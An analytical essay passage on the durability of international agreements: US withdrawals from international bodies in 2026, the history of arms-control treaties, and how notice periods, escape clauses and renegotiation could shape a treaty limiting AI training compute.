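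Survival is a low standard, because an AI organisation could keep its secretariat and annual meeting after the United States left but lose its influence over most of the companies that build frontier models. Other countries might also leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries withdrew within five years.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

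On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies "as soon as possible", 35 of them outside the United Nations and 31 within it (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). For the UN bodies, withdrawal means that American agencies stop participating or paying, as far as the law permits. The White House justified the withdrawals in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) by saying that the bodies acted against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty.

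None of the 66 has AI as its main subject, but several work on it. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights on the internet, has issued joint statements on AI. The UN Conference on Trade and Development advises poorer countries on AI, and the UN University researches it. The UN System Chief Executives Board coordinates UN agencies' work, including on AI. The list does not include the bodies that matter most for AI, such as the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

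UNESCO, whose members adopted the recommendation on AI ethics, is not on the list either, but only because the United States had already decided to leave it. That exit, the third, takes effect on 31 December 2026. The United States also left in the 1980s and in 2018, and returned both times. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that it rejoined in 2023 partly to keep China from gaining influence over global standards in its absence. Rivalry can therefore lead a government to rejoin an institution as well as to leave one.

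The length of the withdrawal list exaggerates its effect. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Other entries are coalitions, funds and programmes. Two of the UN bodies listed, the UN University and the Chief Executives Board, have no member states, so no state can leave them. The UN University published this assessment and has an interest in the matter. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) finds the practical effect hard to measure because the administration was already disengaging from some of the bodies.

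The list includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons. Its inclusion is more worrying for AI than its small budget suggests, because an AI incident-reporting rule would also cost little and produce benefits that officials can't easily quantify. The register was still listed after a review of whether each body served American interests.

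### How four agreements ended

Security agreements with named limits have also ended, usually without a secret plot. The table compares four to which the United States belonged.

| Agreement | How it ended | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 under a clause on "extraordinary events" | The treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles | Russia abandoned the START II treaty the day after the American exit took effect |
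| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 under a similar clause | Russia had deployed a banned missile, which Russia denied | The United States tested a formerly banned type of missile within weeks; Russia ended its own moratorium on deployment in 2025 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The United States stopped taking part in May 2018; the deal had no withdrawal clause | Some limits would expire, and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or regional conduct | American sanctions returned; Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
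| New START, 2010 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which no clause provided for; the treaty expired in February 2026 | Russia accused the United States of breaching the treaty and seeking its defeat in Ukraine | Russia said it would respect the numerical limits until expiry; no successor was ready |

The "extraordinary events" clause did little to stop governments from withdrawing. A government had to explain which events had endangered its "supreme interests", but it decided for itself whether they had. The clause gave the other side six months to prepare but no way to keep the treaty in force.

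Power had shifted before both American withdrawals from missile treaties. By 2001, when the United States announced it would leave the ABM Treaty, Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences. In 2019, American officials justified leaving the INF Treaty partly by pointing to China, which had built up a large force of intermediate-range missiles while the treaty bound only Washington and Moscow. A limit on AI between the United States and China would be vulnerable in the same way if a third country began to catch up.

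In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. Five years of complaints failed to change Russia's behaviour, and the treaty collapsed. Verification can reveal cheating, but governments also need a way to respond to it without leaving the agreement.

The Iran deal is the clearest case of a change of government ending an agreement. In March 2015, forty-seven Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Leicht considers the deal far more effective than many other efforts to stop nuclear proliferation, but Trump withdrew from it, partly because he objected to what it left out.

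The consequences of leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also came late. When the United States announced its withdrawal in 2001, Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In 2018 he presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to it. A president who values quick results will tend to overlook consequences that take so long to appear.

### Clauses that help an agreement survive

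A **notice period** gives the other members, and sometimes voters, time to respond. In July 2020 the United States gave the required year's notice that it would leave the World Health Organization. Joe Biden took office before the year was up and cancelled the withdrawal. Donald Trump gave notice again in January 2025, but this time no presidential election fell within the year.

An exit clause can also make states more willing to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the argument that a right to leave insures a state against changes in the world or departures by other members, while a long wait before leaving protects it from sudden opportunism by its partners. Governments have to weigh the two, because a longer wait makes the insurance less useful.

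A fixed term forces governments to decide regularly whether an agreement still suits them. New START ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The United States and Russia agreed to that extension only days before the first term ended in 2021. When the extension ended, they needed a new agreement, but relations were far too poor to negotiate one.

A known end date also weakens the threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in a repeated game. In the final year, neither side can punish the other later, so each may as well race. If both expect that, the threat no longer deters racing in the year before, and so on back to the first year. Governments rarely reason so strictly, and New START's limits lasted to the end of its term. A likely renewal avoids most of the problem because neither side knows which year will be the last.

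Renegotiation can keep a treaty up to date, provided members do not have to threaten to leave to get it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend that organisations review members' grievances together at regular intervals instead of answering each demand as it comes. In an AI agreement, members could use scheduled reviews to deal with thresholds and new members before any of them had committed to an ultimatum.

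An **escape clause** lets a state set aside one obligation without leaving the whole agreement. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had one that would suit AI well. If a country outside the treaty built ships that threatened a member's security, that member could exceed its limit after notifying the others, who could then build more in proportion. An AI agreement could let members raise a training cap in the same way if an outsider came close to the cap. Inspections and incident reports would continue, whereas a full withdrawal would end them.

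Exchanging concessions in stages reduces what either side loses if the other walks away, but only if both can reverse their steps at a similar speed. Before most sanctions were lifted in January 2016, Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The United States could restore its sanctions within months, while Iran needed much longer to rebuild. A deal that trades chips for incident reports has the opposite imbalance, because the buyer keeps the chips that have arrived and can stop sending reports the next day.

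### Does approval by the Senate protect an agreement?

The Senate approved three of the four agreements, two of them almost unanimously. Presidents George W. Bush and Donald Trump nevertheless left the ABM and INF treaties without asking the Senate. American courts have avoided deciding whether presidents may do this. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan.

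*Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, a Yale Law Journal article, argues that leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Under this "mirror principle", a president could act alone to end an agreement that a president had lawfully made without Congress, but could not leave a treaty without Congress. The principle is a view of what the law should require, and presidents have not followed it.

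Congress can protect an agreement more directly by passing a law. Since December 2023, a statute has barred presidents from leaving NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate approves or Congress passes an act allowing it. No court has tested the statute. Congress could attach a similar condition to an AI agreement, though a Congress willing to do that would probably also approve a treaty.

Legal form may matter more for rejoining an agreement than for leaving it. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later on Biden's signature, and gave notice of withdrawal again in 2025. The withdrawal order of January 2026 also covers the UN's 1992 climate convention, which, unlike the Paris agreement, the Senate approved. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president would need another two-thirds Senate vote to rejoin the convention. The United States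 could therefore leave and rejoin an executive agreement on AI every few years, but it might never rejoin a treaty after leaving it once.

Domestic law offers an agreement some protection against changes in government and power. If Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents to a federal agency, that duty would continue even if a president stopped sharing the reports with Beijing. A later government could then resume the exchange without rebuilding the reporting system.

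### How could states get out of a limit on AI?

Most exit clauses are for states that want to leave a treaty early. Finke reviewed comparable treaties on arms and the environment and found that none set conditions for success that would end the treaty. A limit on AI needs such conditions more than a ban on germ weapons does, because members give up large economic benefits for as long as the limit lasts.

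Finke looked for "relaxation conditions", tests that would let members raise the limit on training compute, probably in steps. A good condition should track the danger, leave no doubt about whether members have met it, preserve their sovereignty and have a successful precedent. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but is not tied to safety. A period without AI incidents is also fairly easy to verify, but a state or company that wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one. Progress in safety research tracks the danger most closely, but there is no agreement yet on how much would be enough.

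Finke therefore proposes to impose the limit first and write the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke partly models this order on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they had agreed on any cuts. Unlike the ozone cuts, restrictions on AI would apply from the start, because AI advances much faster than damage to the ozone layer did.

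The proposal favours whichever member most wants to race, because that member can reject every condition for five years, then refuse the extension and let the limit lapse. Developers who expect this would also spend the last year preparing to race, as Finke acknowledges in discussing fixed terms. If the existing limit stayed in force until members agreed on a new one, delay would favour cautious members instead, but fewer governments would sign.

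The four-month notice period is meant to ensure that members could resume their own work before a country outside the agreement, having obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit, finished building a data centre for them. Finke cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, while the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allowed twelve. Four months is therefore roughly the shortest warning members could expect.

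That is short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*. Finke would drop the right to withdraw altogether if no one outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. One reason is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed no exit before a fixed date and then required two years' notice.

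A four-month notice period is better suited to dealing with threats from outsiders than to preventing a member from leaving. It would rarely allow enough time for an election to reverse a withdrawal, as one did when the United States had given notice to leave the World Health Organization. An escape clause like the one in the London treaty would let members respond to outsiders just as quickly, while the agreement could require much longer notice for leaving altogether.

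### Do bargains last longer than rules?

The case for bargains is that each side keeps deals that benefit it. A new president who inherits a steady supply of minerals has an obvious reason to continue it, whatever the last president believed. The parties don't have to share a philosophy of world order or wait a decade for the benefits to even out.

A uranium deal between Russia and the United States supports this view. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sell it to the Americans as fuel for power stations. Deliveries continued until 2013, as planned, through three American presidencies and a war in Georgia that badly damaged relations. Disputes over price threatened the deal in the 1990s, and in 2002 the companies involved agreed to link the price to the market.

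The case against bargains is that they end when the value of the goods exchanged changes. In the hypothetical exchange between countries A and B, suppose A values the minerals at 8 and the advantage it loses by licensing the chips at 5. B values the chips at 9 and the minerals it gives up at 4. A gains 3 and B gains 5. Then A finds another supplier and values B's minerals at only 4. A now loses 1 by continuing, but the two countries together still gain 4, so B can save the deal by adding a payment of 2. If B later learns to make good chips itself and values A's at only 4, the two countries together lose 1, and no payment can save the deal.

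A change in prices ends a bargain only if it wipes out the joint gain or makes renegotiating too difficult. Russia's uranium sales survived because both sides still gained and could adjust the price. Russia did not renew them after 2013, when it wanted to sell fuel on ordinary commercial terms.

General rules depend less than bargains on the value of any one exchange. A member of an incident-reporting system may get nothing from one partner for years and still value the warnings from a dozen others. But those benefits are easy to overlook, as the fate of the arms register suggests, and a new government may notice only the obligations. Bargains are therefore more likely to last through changes of government, while general rules are more likely to last through changes in markets or technology.

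The four agreements can't show whether explicit exchanges are less durable than shared limits. The Iran deal was the most explicit exchange, trading sanctions relief for nuclear limits, and the United States left it in under three years. The ABM and INF treaties, which set the same limits for both sides, each lasted about thirty years. But the Iran deal was also non-binding and bitterly disputed in Washington from the start, so its short life may have had little to do with its being an exchange.

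In an AI deal, the value of what each side offers can change faster than governments do. Less than a year after Trump opened sales of the H200 to China, Bessent was describing a shortage of orders. An exchange of chips for safety commitments would need to be renegotiated often, and every round would give each side a chance to hold out for more. Keohane's argument suggests putting such exchanges inside a standing institution, where officials already know each other and have agreed on what they are counting. Each new round of bargaining would then use up less of what the two sides stand to gain. The trade truce between Washington and Beijing comes up for renewal again in January, and only the new Board of Trade could serve as that institution for it.
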